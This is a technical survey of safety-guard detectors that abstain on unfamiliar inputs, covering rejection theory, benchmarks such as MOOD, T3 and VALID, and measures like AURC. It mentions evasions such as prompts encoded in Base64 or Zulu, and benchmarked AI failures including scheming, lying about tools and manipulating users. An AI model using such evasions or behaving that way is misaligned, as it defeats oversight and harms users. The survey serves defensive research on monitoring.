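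Narasimhan and colleagues derived essentially the same rule and showed that it includes two older rules as special cases. It reduces to Chow's rule, which uses only r(x), if unfamiliar inputs don't matter, and to the density ratio alone if mistakes on familiar inputs don't matter.

The best rule adds the two quantities, so it can abstain on an input that would pass a separate check on each. Suppose λ is 0.10 and an input's expected loss and unfamiliarity term are both 0.06. Each is below λ, but their sum is 0.12, so the detector should abstain. Franc and colleagues compared such rules on artificial data, requiring each rule to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. A rule based only on the density ratio made errors on 15.7% of the familiar inputs it accepted, compared with 13.3% for the best combination. A rule based only on expected loss couldn't meet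 the requirements.

The theory also shows that the gate relies on two assumptions. The first concerns p_O, the unknown distribution of unfamiliar text. A gate that uses density alone assumes p_O is uniform, which is a poor description of what people write. A background model replaces that assumption with a rough estimate of p_O.

Second, the gate ignores p, the share of inputs that are unsafe. The density of familiar text is p·f_u(x) + (1 − p)·f_s(x), so if 1% of inputs are unsafe, the unsafe density is multiplied by only 0.01. The best rule would therefore abstain on unsafe-looking text more readily than the gate, which uses the larger density unweighted. Ignoring p is reasonable for an operator who cares more about getting verdicts on rare unsafe text than the theory assumes, since the theory penalizes every abstention equally.

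Real detectors don't know any of these distributions. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, show what is possible without them. Their algorithm receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled inputs from the new source. It considers every classifier in a chosen family that agrees with all the training labels, and abstains on the inputs that minimize the worst loss any of these classifiers could imply. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs α, the expected loss is at most

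α · D + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

where D is the statistical distance between the training inputs and the new ones, from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common, and d measures the complexity of the family of classifiers. If 10% of the new inputs are of a kind missing from the training data and an abstention costs 0.2, the first term is 0.02. With 10,000 examples and a complexity of 10, the second term is about 0.03. The total is about what an operator would achieve by knowing exactly which inputs were unfamiliar and abstaining on those.

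The guarantee requires some classifier in the family to label every input correctly, so it doesn't cover ambiguous questions like the nurse's. The algorithm also needs a batch of the new inputs before it can select which ones to abstain on. A two-density gate can accept or abstain on each input as it arrives, but it has no comparable guarantee, because its cutoff depends only on familiar text.

A detector doesn't always need to abstain when the statistical distance between its training text and its new inputs is large. Suppose half of the training text is medical and a hospital then uses the detector only for medical questions. The distance is 0.5, although every question is of a familiar kind. Kalai and Kanade give a tighter bound for such cases, which shows that the detector's error rate can at most double. If that rate was low to begin with, judging every question is better than abstaining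 on half of them.

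## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Guard models can miss most harmful requests that take an unfamiliar form. *AdaptiveGuard* describes a small test in which Llama Guard (8B) caught 72 of 100 harmful prompts in plain English. It caught only 20 of the same prompts when the researchers hid them in computer code, and 12 when they encoded them in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

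A test for unfamiliarity might flag such prompts even when the guard scores them as safe. It may also flag a lot of harmless text, and most published experiments measure these false alarms much less carefully than the correct detections.

### Failures left out of the training data

Existing guards are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their developers trained them on very large safety datasets. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guards for *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They used 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure missing from the training data. Their benchmark, MOOD, covers more than content safety. In some conversations the chatbot lies about a failed software command, and in one it praises a user who claims to have murdered 13 people.

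Feng and colleagues added two tests for unfamiliarity. The first fits a Gaussian to the guard's internal activity on safe conversations and measures a new conversation's Mahalanobis distance from it. The second measures the conversation's perplexity under a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The combined score is

combined score = guard's score + λ × unfamiliarity score

The experiments used the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. Anything above the threshold counted as a detected failure, so the system had no separate way to abstain.

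The table shows recall for guards built on Gemma 2 (9B). The last row is calculated from the others.

| Test set | Guard alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
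| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

In the main reported result, average recall rises from 39% to 45%, but these averages include the familiar unsafe conversations that the guard was trained to catch. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rises from 31% to 38% or 39%. This gain is slightly larger than the reported one, but the system still misses about three in five unfamiliar failures.

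Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. On the two sets about tools and the one about insecure code, neither version catches more than 9% of failures. Feng and colleagues explain that perplexity averages over a whole conversation, so a few strange words have little effect. In the earlier invented example, familiar text averaged −3 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.125 for texts of 400 tokens. Ten tokens at −9 would lower the average of such a text by 0.15, or 1.2 standard deviations. A gate that withholds 1% of familiar text has its cutoff 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, so it would let the conversation through.

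The gain also depends on the false-positive limit, and an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms is likely to gain little from the distance test. The test raised average recall by only about 1 percentage point, from 33.7% to 34.9%, when the limit was 0.5%, compared with 12 points, from 44.1% to 56.3%, when it was 2%.

Feng and colleagues report that a small guard with both tests does better than one about 20 times its size. The small guard, built on Qwen2.5 (1.5B), reached an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32B guard without the tests. This advantage came mostly from scheming, where the small guard caught 43% of failures and the large guard caught 25%. But the small guard had already caught 36% without the tests. The large guard was better on familiar failures and much better at recognizing attempts to control the user. Adding both tests to the large guard raised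 its average recall to 43.5%.

A developer could instead add more kinds of failure to the training data. Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven unfamiliar sets and tested them on the seventh. To separate the effect of variety from that of similarity between the sets, they compared each guard with a group of guards each trained on one of the six. Variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference on most of the other sets.

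Feng and colleagues trained an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest of their scores, hoping that the scores would differ on unfamiliar conversations. The models mostly made the same mistakes, and the ensemble did no better than a single guard, with an average recall of 37.1%.

### Learning from the attacks it catches

The guard in *AdaptiveGuard* comes closer to a two-density gate, because it measures the distance to the nearer of two classes, safe and unsafe. *AdaptiveGuard* trains it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all shorter than 100 characters. It also uses 17,176 jailbreak prompts to train the guard to separate jailbreaks from ordinary text, so the guard's training already included attacks of this general kind.

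The unfamiliar inputs were 1,050 harmful prompts rewritten using ten attack methods. Some methods encoded the prompt or translated it into Zulu, while others wrapped it in a story or role-play instructions. The familiar inputs were 954 ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe. The gate flagged an input if its distance was above the 99th percentile of distances in the training data.

The detector flagged 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of the inputs it flagged were attacks, so it must also have flagged about 33 of the 954 familiar prompts, or 3.5%. A cutoff at the 99th percentile should flag only 1% of familiar prompts. The rate was probably higher because the researchers set the cutoff on the training data instead of held-out prompts.

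The test contained no harmless unfamiliar text. Many of the attacks were much longer than the training prompts, and several didn't look like English sentences. A gate that flagged everything except short English questions would have scored just as well.

The system also updates the guard after each prompt it catches, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The researchers updated a fresh copy of the guard for each attack method and tested it on 50 held-out prompts made with the same method. The guard needed a median of two updates to reach its best recall, while Llama Guard needed four with the same procedure.

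Two examples may be enough because many of these attacks are fixed templates. Once the guard has learned the template, it can recognize a new request inside it. Prompts written in Base64 or Zulu have much less wording in common, and the guard took longer to learn them.

F1 on the familiar prompts changed by at most about 0.4 percentage points during the LoRA updates. Updating all the guard's parameters reduced F1 to 80%, compared with 85% with LoRA. A guard that has learned to flag harmful Zulu prompts might now flag every message in Zulu, but this test would not detect that because the familiar prompts were in English.

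The updates also relied on knowing that every prompt used for them was an attack. A real gate would also catch harmless text. If 0.1% of 100,000 inputs were unfamiliar attacks and the rest were familiar, then at the error rates above the gate would catch about 96 of the attacks and 3,500 familiar inputs. If the system learned all of them as unsafe, about 97% of its new examples would be wrong or unnecessary, so someone has to label the caught inputs before the guard learns from them.

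### Blocking whatever is atypical

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a system that learns only from safe prompts, about 40,000 of them from three public collections of instructions, and treats anything sufficiently different as harmful. T3 converts each prompt into three embeddings and measures how the prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the stored safe prompts. A density model fitted to these measurements then scores the prompt.

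T3 can also stop a reply while a language model is writing it. Checking after every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on 18 benchmarks of toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks and other harms. They fixed recall rather than the false-positive rate, choosing the threshold for each benchmark that caught 95% of the harmful prompts and then counting how many safe prompts it flagged. The table compares the better of T3's two versions with the best other method in their results.

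| Benchmark | T3: false positives at 95% recall | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 15.8% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3) |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
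| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
| XSTest | 81.4% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

T3 does very well on some of these benchmarks, but its advertised reductions in false positives are overstated. Ganguly and colleagues describe its OffensEval result as 37 times better than the best baseline, a guard called DuoGuard with a false-positive rate of 75.2%. However, the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, has a lower rate in the same table, and T3's improvement over it is about 26-fold. On the Davidson benchmark, they compare T3's 3.5% with DuoGuard's 61.7%, but the Perspective API's rate is 10.7%, about three times T3's.

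Some guards have a false-positive rate of 100% because the comparison requires them to catch 95% of harmful prompts. WildGuard, for example, gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so if its verdicts catch fewer than 95%, it can reach that level only by flagging everything. When Ganguly and colleagues used Llama Guard 3's underlying scores instead of its verdicts, its false-positive rate on OffensEval fell from 100% to 70%.

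The safe prompts are a more serious problem. They came from the same collections of instructions as T3's training data, while the harmful ones came from each benchmark. OffensEval contains social media posts, so a detector could get an excellent result just by distinguishing posts from instructions. Testing T3 on harmless posts would have shown whether it was doing this.

This may also be why T3 is so good at detecting harmful requests about computer code and human resources. Its false-positive rates in those two domains are below 1%, measured on harmful requests from Kang and colleagues' benchmark. The benchmark also has a harmless request for every harmful one, and T3's false-alarm rate on the harmless requests would be much more informative. Ganguly and colleagues used five of the benchmark's domains, but not finance or law.

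T3 is weakest on benchmarks such as BeaverTails and XSTest, where many harmful requests are worded like ordinary questions. It did catch harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, with a false-positive rate of 4.4%, but was no better than chance on pairs of chatbot replies that differed only slightly. The "safe" replies in that test contained profanity, so T3 had learned that profanity was typical.

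Some of the measurements depend on the other prompts in the same batch. A harmful prompt might therefore score differently when tested alongside many similar ones than when it arrives alone, as most prompts do in a real product.

### Harmless text that looks strange

The MOOD benchmark includes a small test of harmless but unfamiliar text. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and used the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard alone flagged none of the translations. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with the distance test 98.4%.

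*AdaptiveGuard* also includes a translation attack, which puts harmful prompts into Zulu. A distance test can detect the unusual language in both cases, but not whether the request is harmful. Similarly, a credit-derivatives contract and a new jailbreak may both be far from everyday chat, and the gate can detect only that neither resembles its training data.

These results cast doubt on one of T3's main claims. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 works equally well in 14 languages, with an AUROC of about 0.98 in each, after training only on safe English text. The safe test prompts were again held-out parts of the training collections. If T3 scored every non-English message as unfamiliar, its AUROC would be high and stable in all the other languages. Testing it on harmless messages in those languages would show whether it does this.

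Chen and colleagues ran a larger test on harmless but unfamiliar text. Their detector, which also learns only from safe text, groups that text into clusters and measures how far a new reply is from the nearest cluster. They set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe text, then ran the detector on two new sources: everyday sentence-completion problems and conversations with a helpful assistant. The first column of results shows how much of this text the detector wrongly flagged on each of six language models.

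| Language model | Flagged at first | Flagged after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (1.5B) | 92.0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral (8B) | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 62.2% | 2.6% |

On every model, the false-positive rate on new text was more than twice the 5% budget. With the new sources included among the safe text, AUROC ranged from 0.27 to 0.75. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, which means that a random unsafe reply usually looked less strange than a random safe one.

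The last column shows the rates after adjusting each cluster's scores as described earlier. The adjustment worked because unfamiliar harmless text and unsafe text were concentrated in different clusters. Each model had between 50 and 200 clusters. Half the unsafe text was in two to nine of them, and half the unfamiliar harmless text was in one to three. These two groups of clusters did not overlap on any model.

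The 1% sample that Chen and colleagues labelled contained about 3,100 unsafe examples and 540 new harmless ones, judging by the sizes of their datasets. Much smaller samples still helped. With around ten labelled unsafe examples, AUROC was already between 0.73 and 0.89.

Feng and colleagues needed even fewer examples to fix the problem with Swahili. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data for the distance test reduced false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no loss of recall on the main test sets.

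In both studies, the harmless examples came from the same source as the text the detector had wrongly flagged. The studies show that an operator can quickly correct a gate for a domain once someone has noticed and labelled its text, but the next unfamiliar domain could cause just as many false alarms.

The correction could also hide unsafe text. If an operator lowers the scores in a cluster of harmless contracts, a contract designed to defraud someone may get a lower score too. Chen and colleagues' unsafe text came from general collections of harmful requests, hate speech and jailbreaks, so their results don't show how often this would happen. Similarly, Feng and colleagues tested safe conversations in Swahili but no harmful ones.

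Asking a language model how certain it is caused fewer false alarms than the distance test. Feng and colleagues prompted a model to rate its certainty about whether a conversation was acceptable, then combined the rating with the guard's score. Average recall on Gemma 2 (9B) rose from 38.8% to 41.2%, and the system flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. The gain in recall was smaller than with the distance test, and recall fell by one percentage point on the smallest Qwen model. Still, asking for certainty may be a better choice for a product with many unusual but harmless users.

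### Keeping a chatbot to one subject

Sometimes the operator wants to exclude unfamiliar subjects even if they are harmless. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a health service's chatbot that an attacker tricks into helping with tax fraud. Their method, VALID, checks the chatbot's reply instead of the user's prompt.

A general language model L writes a reply y to a prompt x. A second model G, trained only on text from the permitted domain, estimates how probable the reply is without reading the prompt. VALID accepts the reply if

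log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ k · N

where N is the length of the reply in tokens and k is a limit chosen by the operator. If the reply fails, L writes another. After T failures, the system returns the word "Abstained".

This is similar to comparing a text with a background model, which here is the general model. Suppose L gives each token of two replies a probability of 0.1. If G gives each token of the first reply 0.05, the log ratio is 1 per token. If G gives each token of the second 0.01, as it might for advice on tax fraud, the log ratio is 3.3 per token. A limit of k = 2 accepts the first reply and rejects the second.

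The method comes with a guarantee for every possible prompt, including a jailbreak. VALID can accept a reply only if L's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times G's. The chance of producing that reply in one attempt is therefore no higher than this limit, and T attempts can raise it at most T times:

probability of reply y ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The right side doesn't contain the prompt, so no attack can change it. With the figures above and one attempt, the limit for a 20-token reply about tax fraud is about 10⁻²⁸. For a health reply of the same length, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁴. This is well above the probability of 10⁻²⁰ that L assigns to the reply, so the limit doesn't restrict that reply.

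The guarantee covers each reply separately, so it doesn't tightly limit the total probability of an off-topic reply. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that gets ten requests a second and can tolerate one bad reply a year. But a million different off-topic replies, each at that limit, could together appear in one request out of 1,000. They acknowledge that adding up the probabilities of all forbidden replies is impractical, so they certify the worst case in a sample.

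In tests on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical question answering, the method reportedly achieved tight limits on off-topic replies with little increase in refusals.

However, an on-topic reply can still be harmful. For example, a reply that tells a poisoner the lethal dose of paracetamol is medical text, and G might score it as ordinary. A health service would therefore need a content-safety detector as well. VALID would mainly help with harmful requests that are also off topic.

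### A cautious threshold for unknown inputs

A system could use a separate threshold for each domain it knows and a stricter one for everything else. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a system for models that choose from a list of answers, such as possible topics for a news story or purposes for a bank customer's message. Of the designs covered here, it comes closest to combining domain thresholds with a test for unfamiliarity, though its tasks are not content safety.

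The system first estimates the risk that its answer is wrong. It then measures how far the input is from stored examples of each known population and assigns it to the nearest population. If the input is farther away than 95% of that population's own examples, the system treats it as unknown. The system answers only if the estimated risk is below the assigned population's threshold.

Saeed and colleagues set the thresholds with Learn-then-Test, aiming for 90% confidence that the error rate among answered inputs is at most 10%. For unknown inputs, they use the stricter of two thresholds, one set on familiar data and the other on two practice datasets that differ from it. The system can still answer an unknown input if the risk looks low enough, so it is more permissive than an abstain gate.

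An earlier version included the distance in its risk estimate. It learned from the practice datasets that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce wrong answers, but this was true of only some new datasets. Some unfamiliar requests were easy, and some familiar-looking questions led to confident mistakes. Saeed and colleagues therefore used distance only to choose the threshold.

In 27 tests on changed data, the error rate exceeded the 10% target three to five times. With the model's highest answer probability as the score and thresholds set the same way, it exceeded the target 5 to 15 times. The guarantee would allow up to about three such failures if it applied to all 27 tests, but it doesn't cover changes the system hasn't seen before.

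Choosing thresholds by population made little difference to these results. Most of the benefit came from a better estimate of risk and from the data used to set the thresholds. This is some evidence against adding complicated routing when the score already works well on new data. A content-safety detector whose scores shift a lot between medicine and law might benefit more from thresholds chosen by domain.

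The stricter threshold also works because SHIFT-JEV can abstain instead of answering. This doesn't carry over directly to content safety, where a detector has no equally cautious option if it must label every text "safe" or "unsafe".

How often each answer is the correct one can change without any input looking unfamiliar. Saeed and colleagues detected 95–99% of such changes by comparing recent answers, 50 at a time, with their usual frequencies. Tests based on confidence or distance missed these changes. An operator could similarly watch the share of text that a detector flags, since scam messages may suddenly become more common without any of them looking unfamiliar.

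Saeed and colleagues also accept updates more cautiously than *AdaptiveGuard* does. Their system keeps an update only if it significantly improves accuracy on held-out examples from the new population and lowers accuracy on earlier ones by no more than 5 percentage points. On the smaller of two Qwen3 models, this rule outperformed the other update methods they tried. On the larger one, it rejected too many useful changes and finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind.

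### Blocking, passing or abstaining

Suppose a general assistant receives 10,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmless questions in Swahili and 10 are jailbreaks. At the rates Feng and colleagues measured, adding the distance test would catch about two more jailbreaks but would also flag about 197 of the Swahili questions.

If the assistant blocks everything the test catches, it refuses nearly all its Swahili speakers to stop two attacks. If it lets those inputs through and records them, it refuses nobody, and developers can later label the inputs and correct the gate, but the two attacks succeed. If it abstains, about 199 inputs go to someone who can tell attacks from harmless inputs if they read Swahili.

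Blocking unfamiliar inputs makes more sense in a narrow product. *AdaptiveGuard* was a collaboration with Transurban, a toll-road company whose assistant answers questions about accounts and invoices. A driver with a billing problem is unlikely to write in Base64, and refusing an odd but innocent question does little harm. A law firm's assistant receives new kinds of contract all the time, so blocking unfamiliar text would make it much less useful.

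Letting inputs through is reasonable when a missed attack would do little damage, or when another safeguard checks the reply. It can also let an operator learn what a new group of users is asking before setting a cutoff. It would be a poor choice for an assistant that can send money or change medical records.

Abstaining is the best response when both kinds of error matter and a reviewer is available. The reviewer can be another model, and Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining a fast test for unfamiliar inputs with a slower model that reasons about the user's intent. But sending difficult inputs to a second model helps little if it has the same blind spots as the first. People can also attack any of these checks, for instance by rewording a harmful request until it resembles familiar text.

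## How to measure a detector that can abstain, and what abstention costs

A gate can make a detector look more accurate simply by withholding verdicts, because a prompt without a verdict doesn't count as an error. Suppose a legal assistant receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, and its detector handles them like this:

| | Safe prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld by the gate | 792 | 30 |
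| Flagged | 182 | 60 |
| Allowed | 8,926 | 10 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 |

The detector gives a verdict on 9,178 prompts, so coverage is 91.8%. It is wrong on 192 of those (182 false alarms and 10 misses), so selective risk is 2.1%.

These two figures leave out what happens to the 822 withheld prompts. In the last column below, a false positive counts as 1, a miss as 64 and a review as 0.2, the same values used earlier to set the width of the ambiguous band.

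| Treatment of withheld prompts | Harmful prompts stopped | Safe prompts blocked | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow them | 60% | 1.8% | 2,742 |
| Block them | 90% | 9.8% | 1,614 |
| Send them to reviewers who make no mistakes | 90% | 1.8% | 986 |

Coverage and selective risk are identical in all three rows. Review gives the best result here, but people would have to read 822 prompts to find 30 harmful ones, or about 27 prompts read for each one found.

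### Why accuracy misleads

A program that allows every prompt is right on 99% of them, so it has 100% coverage and 1% selective risk. It beats the gated detector on both measures, even though it blocks no harmful prompts.

Weighting the errors fixes this particular problem. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy often fails when one class is rare, and defines selective risk for any measure of loss:

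selective risk = total loss on inputs with a verdict / number of inputs with a verdict

With a miss counted as 64, the gated detector has a selective risk of 0.09, compared with 0.64 for the program that allows everything. But a detector can lower its selective risk by abstaining on every hard prompt. For example, a detector that gives a verdict only on "Suggest a soup for a cold evening" will have a selective risk of zero.

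Accuracy can also hide the value of review. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied comment moderation with a limited number of human reviews. If people review a share α of the comments and always judge them correctly, then

combined accuracy = detector's accuracy + α × review efficiency

where review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the detector would have got wrong. Suppose the legal detector would have allowed everything the gate withheld. Its accuracy alone would be 97.8%, and its review efficiency is 30/822, or 3.6%. Review then raises accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, to 98.1%, although it raises recall from 60% to 90%.

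Kivlichan and colleagues prefer a version of their measure based on the area under a curve, because accuracy looks too good when toxic comments are rare. They also found that sending reviewers the comments the model was least certain about worked better than the common practice of sending those with the highest toxicity scores.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as a detector gives more verdicts. To draw one, we sort the verdicts from most to least confident and calculate the error rate for the first verdict, the first two, and so on.

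The fictional detector scored ten prompts earlier, with a threshold of 0.5. If confidence is the distance between a prompt's score and 0.5, the detector's four most confident verdicts (on the soup, the threat, the poisoning and the frozen process) are right. The fifth, on the nurse's question, is wrong, so selective risk at 50% coverage is 20%. The other two errors are the seventh and ninth verdicts, on the letter to the grandmother and the bank's training request, so selective risk at full coverage is 30%.

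The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average of these error rates:

AURC = (R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)) / N

where R(k) is the error rate among the k most confident verdicts. For the ten prompts it is 0.154. It would be 0.065 if the three errors came last, and about 0.30 if confidence had nothing to do with correctness.

AURC puts a lot of weight on the most confident errors. In a list of ten predictions ranked from most to least confident, moving the only error from first place to second lowers the area by 0.1, but moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC can get worse even when the classifier or the ranking improves.

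They propose dividing the number of errors among accepted verdicts by the number of all inputs, including the withheld ones. In the legal example, this "generalized risk" is 192/10,000, or 1.9%. With this measure, moving an error down one place in the list of ten lowers the area by 0.01, wherever the error starts. The change substantially altered the ranking of confidence measures on five of the six datasets they tested.

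Selective risk is still the right figure for telling users how often the verdicts they receive are wrong. Both areas average over all levels of coverage, including many that no operator would choose. A two-density detector also doesn't have a single curve, because it can withhold a verdict for either unfamiliarity or ambiguity. An operator can fix the ambiguous band and vary the gate, or fix the gate and vary the band, and should report which was varied.

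### CorrectGuard

Drawing a risk-coverage curve for real traffic requires correct labels, which many operators can't collect. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) explains that privacy rules and contracts often forbid people from reading customers' prompts. Commercial guards may also return only a verdict, with no score to sort inputs by.

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft therefore trained a second model to estimate the chance that a guard's verdict is right, given only the prompt and the verdict. They used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary instructions, holding out each in turn and training on the other 12.

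The three guards they tested made many errors on this material. Their average accuracy ranged from 58% for Granite Guardian (2B) to 69% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, mostly because they missed about half of the unsafe inputs. Sorting the verdicts by the second model's estimates helped considerably:

| | All verdicts, unsorted | Best second model for each guard |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.33–0.44 | 0.17–0.22 |
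| Coverage at 10% risk | – | 23.8–36.1% |
| Coverage at 15% risk | – | 37.5–52.0% |

Even with the best second model, an operator who wanted at most 10% of verdicts to be wrong would have to withhold about two-thirds to three-quarters of them. These figures are probably optimistic, because they use the cutoff that worked best on the test results, and an operator has to choose a cutoff beforehand.

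Faulkner and colleagues warn against judging a system by AURC alone. For example, one of their models, which received only a scrambled binary fingerprint of each prompt to protect privacy, reduced AURC by 18–35%. At 10% risk, however, it kept only 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts and under 2% of the other two guards' verdicts.

The second model's probabilities were also poorly calibrated on new datasets, with an average error of at least 20 percentage points. The model can help decide which verdicts to withhold, but averaging its estimates would be a poor way to measure a guard's accuracy in production.

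Some of the benefit may come from using a better detector. When a verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", predicting whether it is right is the same as classifying the prompt again. Given ten examples, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether Granite Guardian's verdict was right 84% of the time, while Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time. An operator who is allowed to send prompts to GPT-5.4 could use it as the detector and skip the guard. Checking the guard's verdicts with a small, inexpensive second model is more practical.

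### Why abstention falls short of the ideal

An ideal detector would withhold all its wrong verdicts before any of its right ones. If a fraction *a* of its verdicts are right when it never abstains, its accuracy at coverage *c* would be 100% for *c* up to *a*, and *a*/*c* above that. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference between this ideal accuracy and a detector's actual accuracy the selective-classification gap.

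In the legal example, the detector would give 222 wrong verdicts if it allowed every prompt the gate withheld. The gate withheld 822 prompts, enough to cover all 222 errors, but only 30 of them were among the prompts it withheld. Accuracy on the remaining prompts is therefore 97.9% instead of 100%.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms. The examples in the middle column apply their terms to content safety.

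| Source of the gap | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the labels themselves | The nurse's question, where the text doesn't show who is asking | Repeated labelling, or more information about the user |
| A model that is too limited | A detector that can't tell a harsh contract from a fraudulent one | A stronger model |
| Poor ranking by confidence | Confident mistakes | A better measure of confidence |
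| Small samples | Only 100 harmful prompts | More test data |
| Imperfect training and changes in the data | A legal product with a detector trained on everyday chat | Training that allows for the change |

The terms can overlap because a stronger model often also ranks its own verdicts better, so an operator can't always attribute the gap to one cause.

Recalibrating a detector's confidence does little to narrow the gap if the verdicts stay in the same order. With only two labels, temperature scaling never changes that order, but Platt scaling of the unsafe score can, because it also shifts the scores. The nurse's question has a difference of 1.27 between its two raw numbers. If another prompt has a difference of −1, the detector is less certain about that prompt, because −1 is closer to zero. Platt scaling with the earlier values of a = 0.5 and b = −1 turns these differences into −0.37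 and −1.5, so the detector becomes less certain about the nurse's question instead. In a domain where all scores are too high, this shift may select better prompts for review.

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) reports a direct test of recalibration in a system that decides which inputs a simpler model can handle. In one setting, two standard methods reduced calibration error from 18.4% to between 4.8% and 7.1%, but coverage fell from 44.6% to about 40–42%.

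Some calibration methods also leave an operator with fewer levels of coverage to choose from. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function to the scores, so all inputs on the same step get the same value. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that isotonic regression merged an average of about 20 confidence levels into five, while Platt scaling kept them all. If a fifth of prompts share one value, the operator must abstain on all of them or none.

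Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap in Rabanser and Papernot's tests, which mostly used images and artificial data. Averaging may help less with guards, because the five guards in Feng and colleagues' ensemble mostly made the same mistakes.

### Coverage can collapse on new text

A coverage target can fail in a new setting, just as a false-positive target can. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) set the confidence cutoff so that a guard would give verdicts on at least 80% of their development data. They then tested the guard on three new benchmarks, which contain records of AI agents' actions or ask the guard to apply a written policy. They compared versions trained with and without a penalty for miscalibrated confidence.

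| Benchmark | Coverage without penalty | F1 on those verdicts | Coverage with penalty | F1 on those verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 87.5% | 73% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 79.9% | 78% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench | 41% | 85.4% | 76% | 82.3% |

The version without the penalty has the higher F1, but it withholds most of its verdicts. Pham and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty because its coverage stays close to the target. To tell which version ranks its verdicts better, we would need to compare them at the same coverage.

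A change of language can have the same effect. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) trained a hate-speech detector on English and sent posts scoring between two thresholds to human review. They chose the thresholds that required the least review while allowing through at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. They then applied those thresholds to the same posts in a mixture of Tamil and English, and in Tamil alone.

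| Language | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | Posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil-English | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

Judged by its automatic errors, the detector is better in Tamil than in English, the language it was trained on. This is because it leaves nearly two-thirds of Tamil posts to reviewers. Another model, HateBERT, made no automatic errors because it sent every post to review.

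A program generated the mixed-language posts, and Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues discarded about a quarter as faulty. Posts by real bilingual users could produce different rates. The thresholds for a two-density gate could fail similarly between medicine and law, so an operator should cap abstentions in each domain and watch for changes.

### Who bears the abstentions

People whose posts go to review may wait hours for a decision that others get immediately. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues point out that these delays could fall on communities that often mix languages.

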